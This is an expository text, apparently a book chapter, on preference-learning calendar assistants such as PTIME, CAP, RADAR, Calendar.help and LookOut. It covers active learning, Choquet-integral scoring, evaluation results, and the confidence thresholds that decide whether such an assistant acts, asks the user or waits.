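An assistant that learns from users' choices among proposed schedules also selects which schedules to propose, so it has some control over what it can learn. Researchers call this active learning. In many applications, the program can ask about whichever example it would learn most from. A calendar assistant has less freedom because the user came to arrange a meeting, and the list the program would learn a lot from may contain nothing she wants. Berry and colleagues wanted a set of options to include the most desirable schedule, give the user different kinds of choices, and help future learning.

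Melinda Gervasio and her collaborators used synthetic users to compare several rules for choosing which schedules PLIANT proposed. PLIANT learned preferences under various conditions, and the rules differed in how they balanced learning against immediate benefit to the user.

A simple rule would be to show the schedules that score highest under the current weights. The user is most likely to want those, and the program may also learn a good deal from her choice among them. It learns little when she picks a good schedule over a terrible one, because even rough weights rank that pair correctly. The weights need refining to rank schedules that score closely near the top. If the weights are badly wrong, the list will include schedules the user dislikes, and her choice will reveal the error.

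The drawback of this rule is that the top-ranked options may be nearly identical, such as the same meeting at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00. Neighbouring slots share almost all their features, so if one scores well, the others do too. A user who has a reason to avoid that morning, perhaps one that isn't on the calendar, then gets three options she can't use.

A test on simulated users can miss this problem if those users can always tell the options apart. If a simulated user's preferences give 9:00 a score of 0.81 and 9:30 a score of 0.80, she picks 9:00 every time, and the program gets a correct comparison that helps it refine its weights. A real person may see no difference and click on either, so the program learns from a nearly random choice. Simulated users also have no unrecorded reason to want a different day, and they don't get annoyed when three suggestions are nearly identical.

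*Simulating Users to Support the Design of Activity Management Systems* (Weber and Pollack, 2005) describes a later synthetic user for PTIME. Weber and Pollack divided the working week into 25 blocks and gave each a value from 1 to 4 for how willing the user was to meet then. Two more values represented how tightly she liked her meetings to cluster and how much notice she needed. A meeting was acceptable only if it satisfied all three preferences. Each day the program decided how to handle twenty random requests, and the simulated user gave feedback in the evening.

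When the simulated user pointed out each wrong decision, the program reduced its errors to 25%, or five a day, in less than thirty days. It took about 500 days to learn her preferences exactly. When she gave only a daily score, the errors didn't disappear until nearly day 3,000. Specific feedback was much more useful, which supports learning from particular choices. But thirty days at 20 requests a day is 600 requests, and the busier of CAP's two users had only about sixteen meetings a week.

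Even the specific feedback didn't always identify which test to change. If the user restored a meeting that the program had rejected, the program could identify the test the meeting had failed and relax it. If she deleted a meeting that the program had accepted, any of the three tests might have been too lenient, so the program went back to changing values at random. Weber and Pollack also note that simulated users can't show which form of feedback real users would prefer.

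A real user can also bypass the list, since PTIME let people add meetings by hand. Someone who types a meeting straight into Thursday at two has seen no suggestions, so her action gives the program no feedback on them. The program can't determine whether the list would have included Thursday at two or whether it would have been useless. These cases probably aren't a random sample, because people likely add meetings by hand when they already know what they want or when earlier suggestions have disappointed them. In the second case, the program loses evidence when its weights are worst.

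When a user added a meeting by hand, the program could have done what CMRadar did and counted the other free hours as rejected. But if she had already agreed to the meeting in person, most of those comparisons between the chosen hour and the other free hours would be false.

Berry and colleagues describe a later version of PTIME that avoided a list of near-identical options by showing the highest-scoring schedules first and adding others that scored lower but differed in kind. They also considered using entropy to adjust the variety to each request. If the possible schedules differ widely, the program can show options that are far apart and learn broad preferences, such as mornings over afternoons. If they are much alike, it can show close alternatives and learn finer preferences. A mixed list is slightly less convenient for the user when the top-scoring schedule suits her, but much more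 helpful when it doesn't.

### When no schedule meets the request

PLIANT's first set of features suited requests that many schedules could satisfy, where the program only has to find the hour the user likes best. An over-constrained request can't be met in full, so something has to be given up. For Alice's ninety-minute meeting with Bob and Chris, PTIME could shorten the meeting, move it, leave somebody out, let it overlap something else, or reschedule another meeting. It could also combine these changes, so the number of candidate schedules grows quickly.

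PTIME therefore recorded most of a request as conditions that a schedule could meet to some degree. A user could type phrases such as "prefer early" or name a participant as optional. The program then linked each condition to one or more of the seven criteria the SRI team had chosen. For example, a range of acceptable lengths counted towards the duration criterion, and the rule that nobody can attend two meetings at once counted towards overlaps. The program scored each schedule on every criterion and had to combine the scores into a single figure.

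The obvious way to combine them is the weighted sum that PLIANT already used. Its weakness is that it can never rank a balanced compromise strictly above both of two opposite extremes. Take three schedules that score as follows on time and length:

- (0.9, 0.1): the meeting stays close to the hour Alice asked for, but she loses most of its length.
- (0.5, 0.5): it moves a little and shrinks a little.
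- (0.1, 0.9): she gets nearly the full length at a very inconvenient time.

With equal weights of 0.5, all three schedules score 0.50. If time gets the larger weight, the first scores highest, and if length does, the third does. No choice of weights makes the middle schedule score higher than both of the others, because its score is always the average of theirs. Yet plenty of people would choose it as a compromise. If Alice picked it every week, a learner restricted to weighted sums still couldn't find weights that predict her choice.

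PTIME replaced the weighted sum with a second-order Choquet integral, a formula that adds a term for every pair of criteria:

$$C(u)=\sum_i a_iu_i+\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}\min(u_i,u_j)$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the schedule's score on criterion *i*, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that criterion, between 0 and 1. The coefficient *a<sub>ij</sub>*, between −1 and 1, measures how criteria *i* and *j* interact. The minimum is the lower of the two scores, so a positive *a<sub>ij</sub>* raises a schedule's overall score only to the extent that the schedule does well on both criteria.

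With *a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 and *a*<sub>12</sub> = 0.4, the three schedules no longer tie:

| Schedule | Separate terms | Interaction term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.27 + 0.03 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.34 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 + 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.03 + 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.34 |

The compromise now wins comfortably. Even a slightly worse compromise at (0.45, 0.45) would win with a score of 0.45, although under a weighted sum it would always lose to at least one of the extremes.

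A negative coefficient describes criteria that can substitute for each other. A user might accept a trip across town if the meeting can run its full length, or a short meeting if it's next door. With *a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub> = 0.7 and *a*<sub>12</sub> = −0.4, the two lopsided schedules each score 0.66, while the balanced one still scores 0.50. If every interaction coefficient is zero, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

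The extra terms didn't require a new learning method. Each minimum is a number the program can compute for any schedule, so PTIME could treat it as one more feature with a weight to learn. The support vector machine could then learn all 28 weights, as long as it kept them within their permitted ranges. But learning more weights generally requires more choices from the user, who might make only a few over-constrained requests in a week.

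A complete Choquet integral would also cover groups of three or more criteria, and for seven criteria it would need 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 coefficients. The SRI researchers stopped at pairs because they hypothesized that this would capture enough and still give a formula that people could specify and a program could search. PTIME therefore couldn't represent a user who minds a late meeting only when it's also long and off-site.

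The search for good schedules also limited the criteria. The team wanted to include a schedule's stability, meaning how well it would hold up if new meetings arrived or existing ones ran over. They left it out because stability depends on the whole schedule, while the program's search method built a score from separate conditions. PTIME therefore could not learn how much its user valued slack in the day, even if her choices showed it clearly.

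Other people's wishes were one of the seven criteria in the formula. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-Criteria Evaluation in User-Centric Distributed Scheduling Agents*, argue that an agent in an open setting should aim to satisfy its own user, and should count the benefit of cooperating with others as part of her satisfaction. The program then has to learn how much weight she gives that criterion, so her assistant would accommodate colleagues as much or as little as she does. This avoids a common scale of convenience points, but it gives a considerate person's colleagues better treatment than a selfish person's.

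### Asking for the first weights

A program that learns only from choices has no preferences to work from at first, so PTIME asked its users for some. *groupTime* showed people sample schedules and asked which they preferred, but the SRI team asked about the criteria directly. To judge a made-up conflict sensibly, a user would have to consider several imaginary calendars and the wishes of everyone involved, whereas most people can say straight away whether overlaps bother them more than short meetings do. PTIME would get real examples later, as people used it.

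In one panel, the user sorted the criteria into four groups by importance. PTIME used the groups to set the weight of each criterion, and the relative positions of each pair of criteria to set the interactions between them. It turned this information into inequalities and solved a linear program to find coefficients that satisfied them. Users could skip any panel, and those who skipped them all started with a plain average, in which each criterion had a weight of one-seventh and there were no interactions.

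PTIME then blended the stated preferences with the learned ones:

$$F'(Z)=\alpha\,A\cdot Z+(1-\alpha)\,W\cdot Z$$

*Z* holds a schedule's scores (including the pair terms), *A* holds the coefficients from the panels, and *W* holds those learned from the user's choices. The designers intended *α*, the weight on *A*, to shrink with use. Suppose the coefficient for location is 0.30 in *A* and 0.05 in *W*. The effective weight is 0.25 when *α* is 0.8 and 0.10 when *α* is 0.2.

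Berry and colleagues acknowledged that the panels could create preferences by asking about them. A user who has never cared where her meetings take place sees "location" among the things to sort and puts it somewhere in the middle. PTIME will then act on this as a stated preference. Forms have a similar effect, since people tend to feel they must fill in a field because it's there.

Prompting users with well-chosen examples can help them notice what they want, as the list of compromises may have done for Helen in the SRI team's sample dialogue. But a question can also create a preference, and the user's answer alone doesn't show whether the preference is newly discovered or newly created. Later choices offer a partial test. If a user keeps choosing distant rooms whenever the time is right, location probably never mattered much to her, and the assistant should lower the weight it gives location.

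If a program wrongly learns that a user prefers nearby rooms, her choices can correct it only if distant rooms appear on the list. The mistaken preference lowers the scores of schedules with distant rooms, so a program that shows only its best guesses may never offer them. The user then chooses only among nearby rooms, and her choices don't contradict the weight. PTIME also included a few lower-scoring schedules that differed in kind, which gave it some chance of finding such a mistake. However, a user who takes the first acceptable option may never read that far down.

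## Did these assistants save their users work?

A calendar assistant can learn its user's preferences quite well and still leave her with as much work as before. She has to read its suggestions, correct the wrong ones, and put up with it in the weeks when it knows little. Researchers who tested these programs measured three things that are easy to confuse:

- agreement, or how often the program picks what the user would have picked
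- the gain from learning, or how much better the program does with what it has learned than without it
- effort saved, or how much less time and trouble the user spends than she would without the program

CAP's 47% measures agreement. Whether CAP saved the secretary any time depends on how long she took to correct a wrong suggestion. Suppose, with invented figures, that she needs five seconds to fill in a field by hand, one second to accept a correct suggestion and six seconds to notice and replace a wrong one. At 47% accuracy she spends an average of 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 6 = 3.65 seconds per field, which saves her a little time. If replacing a wrong value takes ten seconds, the average rises to 5.77 seconds, which is slower than filling in the field by hand.

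Freed and colleagues used the same reasoning for the part of RADAR that filled in forms from email. A missed prediction leaves the user with only the work she would have done anyway, while a wrong one adds to it, so they preferred the program to miss. The part that spotted tasks in incoming email was just as cautious. Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009), in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*, report that in one test it found 47 of the 102 task labels that applied to a set of emails and added only 6 wrong ones. Missing more than half the labels looks like poor agreement, but the users were novices who might have wasted time on false alarms. The designers thought that experts, who can dismiss a bad suggestion quickly, might do better with more suggestions.

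The main tests divide up like this:

| System | Agreement | Gain from learning | Effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Replay of two real calendars | Comparison with the user's most common value | None |
| MIT agent | Simulated users | Fewer errors over time | None |
| PTIME | Simulated users | CALO's yearly tests | Perceived usefulness only |
| RADAR | Parts of the system only | Versions with and without learning | Work finished in two hours |
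| Calendar.help | Parts of the system only | None | Users' own estimates |

### CALO's yearly tests

CALO and RADAR were both part of DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns programme and had to test their systems every year. As the programme's name suggests, they mainly had to demonstrate learning. PTIME needed to work as a calendar tool only well enough to have something to learn from.

*Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) describes experiments that the researchers designed to measure how much learning improved performance, in a controlled setting meant to imitate a period of real use. At the start of the project, they didn't know how robust and usable the software would have to be for such a test to work. Most of them were technologists whose training had prepared them for laboratory evaluation.

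In the Year 2 test, fifteen people, including some of the system's authors, used it for a week. That is very short, given that CAP's designers estimated it had needed one to two months. The participating authors also knew how the system was meant to be used and had reasons to forgive its faults. A test like this can show that a program has started to learn, but not that anyone would want to keep using it.

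In a 2011 article, the PTIME team evaluated how useful people judged the system to be. This matters because people won't adopt a tool they think is useless, but it isn't a measurement of time saved. How useful people find a tool may not match how much time it saves them, as happened in one of RADAR's tests.

The team's fullest account of what it had learned about testing is Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, which looks back over six years of the project. Yorke-Smith, one of its co-authors, condenses it into six lessons:

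1. Plan an evaluation around the setting where people will use the technology and the competing interests of everyone involved.
2. Don't judge one component by the performance of the whole system, or the whole system by one component.
3. Systems that adapt to their users need evaluation methods of their own.
4. Test in real use when a laboratory can't reproduce the things that affect how users behave.
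5. Expect testing in real use to add a lot of development work.
6. A test in real use succeeds or fails on how easily people can adopt the system.

They most regretted that CALO's tests had focused too little on whether the technology was useful and usable. The fourth lesson is especially relevant to calendars, because a laboratory can't easily reproduce a user's relationship with her boss or her memory of last week's bad meeting.

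The last three lessons also conflict with each other. To find out whether PTIME helped people, the researchers needed people to run their real calendars on it. Nobody will do that unless the program is about as reliable as their existing calendar, and building something that reliable takes far more work than building a research prototype. *Evaluating user-adaptive systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) had already described the difficulty of collecting enough data without a fully working, deployed system.

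### RADAR's conference crisis

RADAR's researchers considered testing it on people's own email but built an imaginary conference for the test instead. Workloads differ so much between people that comparisons would have been difficult, and using real email would have exposed the private messages of everyone who wrote to the participants.

*The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) describes a test in which each participant stood in for a conference planner who was suddenly unavailable. The four-day conference had more than 130 talks and posters and had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. The participant's inbox held 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. After half an hour of instruction, participants had two hours to rebuild the schedule, correct the conference website, change catering and equipment orders, and send the conference chair a final briefing.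 They were paid a high hourly rate and could earn up to $20 more for reaching milestones, most of it for a workable schedule.

Outside evaluators designed the crisis and scored the results from 0 to 1. The schedule counted for two-thirds of the score, and the website and the briefing for a sixth each. Participants lost points for overspending and for asking too many people to give up rooms they had reserved.

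The first of three groups used ordinary office software, including Outlook and a spreadsheet. The second used RADAR without anything it had learned from use. The third used RADAR after junior members of the project, mostly unfamiliar with its learning methods, had trained it by using it. The two versions of RADAR differed only in what the program had learned through ordinary use. That could include a room's capacity, if the user looked it up when RADAR asked, but not the specifications of the whole campus copied in at once.

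Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System*, give these average scores:

| Group | Participants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 29 | 0.452 |
| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.492 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.605 |

Learning therefore added 0.113, about three-quarters of RADAR's advantage over ordinary software. This result is quite solid, since two other estimates are close to it. The 2006 report scored the same experiment with an earlier version of the scoring program and put the gain at 0.099. Freed and colleagues' figures for the same year, with eighteen people per group, show a gain of 0.121.

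The benefit of RADAR without learning is much less certain. It is 0.027 in the 2006 report, 0.040 in the 2007 paper and 0.107 in the figures from Freed and colleagues. The researchers also tested the group with ordinary software in autumn 2005 and both RADAR groups the following spring, so some of the measured benefit could come from differences in who signed up. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions of RADAR.

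The group with learning scored higher overall, but only 28% of its participants wrote the briefing that the conference chair had asked for, compared with 56% in the group without learning. The researchers attributed this to how people divided their time. A test of the email classifier alone would have missed the difference, and someone who looked only at the briefing scores might have blamed the classifier for it, which is the mistake that the second PTIME lesson warns against.

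Participants scored a third higher with RADAR but didn't notice much benefit. On a seven-point scale where lower is better, they rated the ordinary software (Outlook and a spreadsheet) 3.6 for ease of use and both versions of RADAR 4.6. For usefulness, they rated the ordinary software 3.2 and RADAR with learning 3.4, which was not a significant difference. The designers admitted that RADAR had known usability flaws at the time. By the following year's test, according to Freed and colleagues, RADAR's users were more confident than users of ordinary software and found the tasks easier.

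That test also included twenty people who used ordinary software with help from a human assistant, a member of the research team who shared the work and prompted them about urgent tasks. They averaged 0.525, compared with 0.409 for people working alone with ordinary software and 0.705 for people using RADAR with learning. RADAR's higher score is limited evidence that it outperforms human assistants in general. The pairs had only just met, so the assistants couldn't draw on years of familiarity, and most of the points were for a schedule, the kind of problem where RADAR's optimiser had an obvious advantage.

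In August 2008 Faulring and colleagues tested a further component that showed novices what to do next and what to skip. It had learned this from experts doing the exercise with other sets of emails. Participants using RADAR scored an average of 0.550 with no learning, 0.706 with everything except the new component, and 0.754 with it. The weakest participants seem to have gained most, since adding the component reduced the spread of scores (the standard deviation) by 44% and the very low scores disappeared.

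### A scripted task and a working life

RADAR's experiments are good evidence that learning from use can help people get more office work done in a fixed time, but much weaker evidence about delegated preferences. The participants had no preferences of their own about the conference and took their criteria for a good schedule from the email messages and the planning manual. RADAR mostly learned how the job works: which rooms are big enough, who tends to give up a reservation, and how to post a changed schedule to the website all at once. Experts could teach this to a program and novices could benefit because the right answer was the same for both, whereas carpool days depend on the individual user.

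A scripted task is still the best way to measure some things. Everyone faces the same crisis, so differences in workload can't explain the results. The researchers can remove the learned parts without changing the rest of the program, and they know enough about the fictional scenario to score answers without asking users how they did. They also made the task too big to finish, so that good participants wouldn't all get the top score.

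But somebody else had trained the program before the participants sat down, whereas in real use the calendar's owner would have to train it herself. Freed and colleagues said that perhaps the biggest unknown was whether users would tolerate RADAR's relatively weak performance early on. A two-hour session can't answer that, or show whether the program keeps up when the user's habits change, whether she gradually stops checking its work, or whether she keeps using it at all. Mistakes also matter more in a real calendar, where one can leave a client waiting in a lobby rather than lower a score by a fraction of a point. People might therefore check the program's work more carefully, which takes time.

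### Calendar.help in real use

People used Calendar.help for real meetings over several months, a kind of use that RADAR's experiments lacked. But the deployment had no comparison group, so its data can't show how the same users would have managed without the assistant.

A subscriber copied "Cal", the assistant, into an email conversation, and Cal emailed the other person some times when the subscriber was free. Handling a request meant answering small questions, such as whether a message concerned an existing meeting. If the software wasn't confident of an answer, or if nobody had automated that question yet, a paid worker read the relevant email and chose the answer. A worker who couldn't answer pressed a button to send the whole request to someone with scheduling expertise, who could read the full correspondence and decide what to do next. In the trials, the same workers did both kinds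 of job, from separate queues.

The designers began in April 2015 with no automation. Six freelance assistants shared an inbox and arranged meetings for eleven busy people. When a situation came up often enough, the designers created a fixed procedure for it. For example, some organisers wanted the other person's phone number on the invitation. At first an assistant had to write and ask for it, but later the system handled this as a standard step.

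The last trial ran from April to August 2016 at a large technology company. Cranshaw and colleagues report that 178 people made 1,894 requests, and that 1,626 of these requests (86%) led to a scheduled meeting. The paper gives the figure as 82%, which doesn't match its own counts. Most of the failures were test requests or came from recruiters trying to meet people who might not have wanted a new job.

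The researchers describe users' engagement as strong and persistent, which was clearly true for some users. One person scheduled 180 meetings in thirteen weeks. But 83 of the 178 users made only one request, and the ten most active accounted for more than half of all meetings. Nobody was paid to take part, so the regular users must have found the service worthwhile. Many of them were probably recruiters, who have to arrange many short calls with strangers. Such calls suit an assistant that has little information about the people involved, and 84% of all requests were for meetings between two people.

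### How much time Calendar.help saved

The evidence on time saved comes from what users told the researchers. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting, and thought this might add up to two or three hours a week. The weekly figure is hard to believe, because saving two hours at five minutes each would take 24 meetings, and the heaviest user in the last trial averaged about thirteen a week. At three to five minutes per meeting, the heaviest user would have saved between 40 and 67 minutes a week, and the average user, with 2.1 meetings a week, between six and eleven minutes.

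These savings took other people's time. Experts had to step in on 61% of Calendar.help requests. Those requests took 19.3 minutes of work on average, and the rest took 2.6 minutes, so the average request used nearly 13 minutes of paid work. If the user's estimate is right, that work saved the user three to five minutes.

This comparison somewhat understates the system's benefit. The difficult requests would also have taken the user much longer than five minutes, and some users most valued not having to chase people who didn't reply. A busy manager may gladly use 13 minutes of an assistant's time to save four of her own, as executives have long done with secretaries. Even so, the arrangement mostly moved the work from one person to another. It would save work overall only if software took over much more of it.

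The people being invited benefited less. They still had to compare the proposed times with their own calendars and write back, and Cal sent reminders if they didn't. The organiser's estimate of the time saved doesn't include this effort. One job candidate complained to a recruiter that Cal was pushy.

### Why the system still needed people

The most common reasons for calling in an expert had little to do with the organiser's preferences. An invitee sent several replies, or one the system didn't expect, in 32% of the escalated requests. None of the proposed times suited everyone in 27%, and somebody didn't answer in 26%. (A request could have more than one reason.) Perfect knowledge of the organiser's preferences would probably have helped a little with finding a time that suited everyone, and hardly at all with the other problems.

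Reading email was also hard for the software of the time. Cranshaw and colleagues tested automatic methods on stored messages. Simple rules found the right meeting length in 62% of requests and the right time in 39%. In 73% of replies, a trained classifier identified exactly which of the offered times the invitee had accepted. A wrong answer could schedule a meeting at a time nobody had agreed to, so 73% was too low for the software to act without a worker checking it. The researchers planned to show workers the software's guesses for confirmation, which would speed up the work and produce labelled examples for training better software.

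People sometimes added things that no procedure would have included. For example, one told a user about a typo in her email signature. Users tended to avoid Cal when arranging a meeting with somebody senior to them, so we can learn little from the trial about the meetings where a scheduling mistake would have been most embarrassing.

### What happened to x.ai

Several companies sold similar services in the same years. According to Cranshaw and colleagues, x.ai and Clara Labs both combined automation with human labour, though neither had published much about how they did this. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg interviewed people who had done the human labour, and Big Medium's *the humans hiding behind the chatbots* quotes her report. One worker said he sometimes spent twelve hours a day clicking on and highlighting phrases, which was "either really boring or incredibly frustrating". It was frustrating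 when people demanded something the service couldn't provide.

Bizzabo, which makes event software, bought x.ai in May 2021. In a statement published by its investor FirstMark as *Congratulations x.ai! Acquired by Bizzabo* (2021), x.ai called 2020 its best year ever, with 363% more users and 182% more meetings scheduled. These are the company's own figures, from an announcement celebrating its sale. If both compare the whole of 2020 with the year before, the average user scheduled about 40% fewer meetings.

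The service closed a few months later. The founder's notice to customers, Bizzabo's *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021), gave 31 October 2021 as its last day. It says the two companies had decided to build x.ai's scheduling technology into Bizzabo's event platform instead of running a separate product. It also describes x.ai as a healthy commercial business.

The change of ownership and the new owner's priorities are the documented causes. Human labour may also have made the service too expensive, or customers may have found it easier to send a link to a booking page. Both explanations are guesses, though Calendar.help's 13 minutes per request make the first plausible. Bizzabo didn't disclose what it paid, according to destinationCRM's *Bizzabo Acquires x.ai* (2021), so we can't use the price to judge whether x.ai was struggling when it was sold.

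## When should an assistant act, ask or do nothing?

When Calendar.help's software couldn't interpret an email with confidence, it could pass the question to a paid worker. Most calendar assistants have had only their user to turn to, so in uncertain cases they can act on their best guess, ask the user, or do nothing. A wrong guess gives her something to undo, a question interrupts her, and doing nothing leaves her to do the work herself. Designers therefore needed a way to estimate how likely the program was to be right, and a rule for choosing among these options based on that estimate.

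### Making fewer suggestions

CAP had an estimate of this kind because it ranked its learned rules by their accuracy on past meetings. Mitchell and colleagues measured how accuracy and coverage changed as CAP used more of the ranked rules. Coverage is the share of cases in which an assistant offers a prediction. For a meeting's location, the top rule alone covered 33% of later meetings and was right 95% of the time. All 52 rules together covered nearly every meeting but were right only 67% of the time. The other 51 rules were therefore right for little more than half of the meetings they added.

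For someone with sixteen meetings a week, the top rule would suggest about five locations a week and get one wrong about once a month. The full list would get about five wrong every week.

The trade-off was similar across all four details of user A's meetings. When CAP used all its rules, its average accuracy was 52% and its coverage was 99%. When it used only strong rules, accuracy rose to 79% and coverage fell to 32%. Per hundred details, using only strong rules produced roughly 26 fewer correct suggestions and roughly 41 fewer wrong ones.

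Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on how long a wrong suggestion takes to fix. Suppose again that the secretary needs five seconds to fill in a detail by hand and one second to accept a correct suggestion, so each correct suggestion saves her four seconds. The table shows the time saved per hundred details, using CAP's figures for user A and two invented correction times.

| Time to replace a wrong suggestion | All rules | Strong rules only |
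|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 156 seconds saved | 93 seconds saved |
| 10 seconds | 36 seconds lost | 65 seconds saved |

An assistant's confidence threshold is the estimated probability of being right above which it suggests or acts. A suggestion is worth showing if that probability is above 20% when corrections are quick, or above 56% when they are slow.

The strong rules probably covered the most routine meetings, where the secretary hardly had to think. A program that makes suggestions only when its confidence is high may therefore save her typing without helping much with the harder decisions.

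### Two thresholds set by the user

The MIT agent's user set two thresholds. Above the first, the agent showed her what it predicted she would do. Above the second, which Kozierok and Maes expected users to set higher, it acted without checking with her. She could also limit such actions to meetings at least a certain time away, so that she had time to reverse a mistake. The agent could give her a report of its recent actions that she hadn't checked.

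To compare a prediction with the thresholds, the agent computed a confidence figure from the five most similar past situations:

$$\text{confidence}=\left(1-\frac{d_{\text{pred}}/n_{\text{pred}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right)\times\frac{n_{\text{total}}}{5}$$

Here *d*<sub>pred</sub> is the distance to the nearest situation in which the user took the predicted action, and *d*<sub>other</sub> is the distance to the nearest one in which she did something else. The agent ignored any of the five situations at a distance greater than 12. Among the rest, *n*<sub>pred</sub> is the number with the predicted action, *n*<sub>other</sub> is the number with a different one (counted as at least 1), and *n*<sub>total</sub> is their sum. The agent set any negative result to zero.

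Take the earlier example, where the user had declined two similar invitations, at distances 2 and 4, and accepted three, at distances 5, 5 and 10. The agent predicts that she will decline the new one, with a confidence of

$$\left(1-\frac{2/2}{5/3}\right)\times\frac{5}{5}=1-0.6=0.4$$

If she had instead declined four of the five, the nearest at distance 2, and accepted the fifth, at distance 8, the confidence would be 1 − (2/4)/(8/1), or about 0.94. With thresholds of 0.3 for suggesting and 0.8 for acting, the agent would suggest declining in the first case and decline by itself in the second. The last factor in the formula lowers the confidence when the situation is unfamiliar. If only three of the five past situations were within the maximum distance, the factor would be three-fifths.

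The agent's confidence score tends to be higher for better predictions, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the agent is right 40% of the time. A user therefore has no obvious way of knowing whether 0.8 is a safe threshold. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of her agent's past predictions, with the confidence of each one and whether it had been right, so that she could set the upper threshold above the scores of most mistakes. They had drawn such graphs only for simulated users, so they didn't yet know where real people would set the thresholds.

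Both thresholds also apply to every prediction, however serious a mistake would be. Wrongly declining a routine seminar is much less serious than wrongly declining a meeting with the director, but the agent would do either at 0.94 confidence.

### Weighing a wrong action against a missed one

LookOut used a support vector machine, the kind of method PTIME later used for preferences, to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something after reading an email. It compared that probability with thresholds to decide whether to open the calendar, ask her or wait. Its designers derived the thresholds from how bad each mistake would be.

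Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants to schedule something. Write *G* for the case where she does and ¬*G* for the case where she doesn't, *A* for acting and ¬*A* for doing nothing, and *u* for the value of each outcome to her. The two expected utilities are

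$$EU(A)=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A)=p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

If she does want to schedule something, acting gains her *b* = *u*(*A*,*G*) − *u*(¬*A*,*G*) compared with doing nothing. If she doesn't, acting costs her *c* = *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*) − *u*(*A*,¬*G*). Acting is the better choice when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when *p* is above

$$p^*=\frac{c}{b+c}$$

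A correct suggestion saved the secretary four seconds and a wrong one wasted one or five, so the same formula gives break-even points of 1/5 and 5/9.

Asking adds a third option, with its own value in each case. If the user wants the appointment, a question is usually a little worse than having the program simply create it. If she doesn't, a question is usually less annoying than an unwanted window. The following utilities are invented, but they fit that pattern:

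| | She wants to schedule | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Only the differences within a column affect the decision. The expected utility is *p* for acting, 0.6 + 0.2*p* for asking and 0.8 − 0.5*p* for doing nothing. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and acting is better than asking when *p* exceeds 0.75. The program should do nothing below 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.75, and act above 0.75.

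For an email with a probability of 0.6, asking is worth 0.72, acting 0.60 and doing nothing 0.50. A program that couldn't ask would open the calendar for this email, because 0.6 is above its single threshold of 0.53.

If acting means sending an invitation to a client, an unwanted action might be worth −1 instead of 0. Horvitz kept his utilities between 0 and 1, but rescaling all the values to fit that range wouldn't change the thresholds. Acting is then worth 2*p* − 1, which is better than asking only when *p* is above 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. If an unwanted invitation is worth −5, that threshold rises to about 0.97. The lower threshold stays at 0.29 because it compares asking with doing nothing. As mistakes become more serious, the program asks in cases where it would previously have acted.

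The harm done by acting or failing to act also depends on the user's circumstances. An unexpected window does more harm when she is concentrating on something else, and less when she has a large screen with room to spare. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold for acting.

LookOut started with default utilities, which users could replace. They could also set the two thresholds directly, which may well be easier than deciding whether a needless question is worth 0.6 or 0.5. The thresholds still imply relative utilities. An upper threshold of 0.75 means that, compared with asking, a wrong action loses three times as much as a right one gains. At 0.9, it loses nine times as much.

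Users who didn't want LookOut to act could have it put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. They could then point at the icon to see a summary of the intended action. This let cautious users see how good the program's choices were before they let it open anything.

The program could also do less when it was unsure of the details. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. Faulring and colleagues describe a similar approach in RADAR. When its email classifier detected a possible task in a message but couldn't identify the type, RADAR put the message in a list of possibly relevant emails. The user could then look for tasks there without having to correct a wrong label.

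### Dividing a meeting into decisions

LookOut made one main decision about each email. Arranging a meeting involves several, and a user may want to delegate only some of them. PTIME's designers, Berry and colleagues, wrote the whole process as a procedure with explicit decision points. The scheduling procedure collected the participants' availability, searched for possible schedules, selected one and confirmed the meeting. If no schedule was possible, it called another procedure to resolve the conflict.

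At the selection step, PTIME could take the highest-scoring schedule or have the user pick from the list. Whether it asked her was designed to depend on her preferences and what she was doing at the time. She might let PTIME choose the hour for a routine meeting but want to decide for herself whether to hold it without Bob, and a single confidence threshold for "scheduling meetings" couldn't represent that difference.

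Users could also give PTIME advice about how to proceed, which the designers divided into authorization, obligation and preference. An authorization permits or forbids an action, such as moving a meeting with the boss. An obligation requires an action when something happens, so a user might insist that PTIME tell her whenever a host cancels. A preference ranks the possible actions, for instance by putting "try another time" ahead of "leave somebody out". (The examples are invented.)

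This kind of advice doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. A user may not be able to rate, on a scale from zero to one, how bad it would be for a program to move her meeting with her boss, but she can easily forbid it. In LookOut's terms, she has rated the mistake as so bad that the probability threshold for acting is almost 1. The designers recognised that pieces of advice could conflict and that old advice could become less relevant. A ban that made sense in a user's first month with PTIME might only lead to needless questions a year later.

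A user could also overrule her own earlier instructions to PTIME. In one of the designers' examples, a user starts with a strong objection to Monday mornings, then weakens it and gives more importance to a particular meeting room. PTIME treated each change as a new version of the scheduling problem and searched again.

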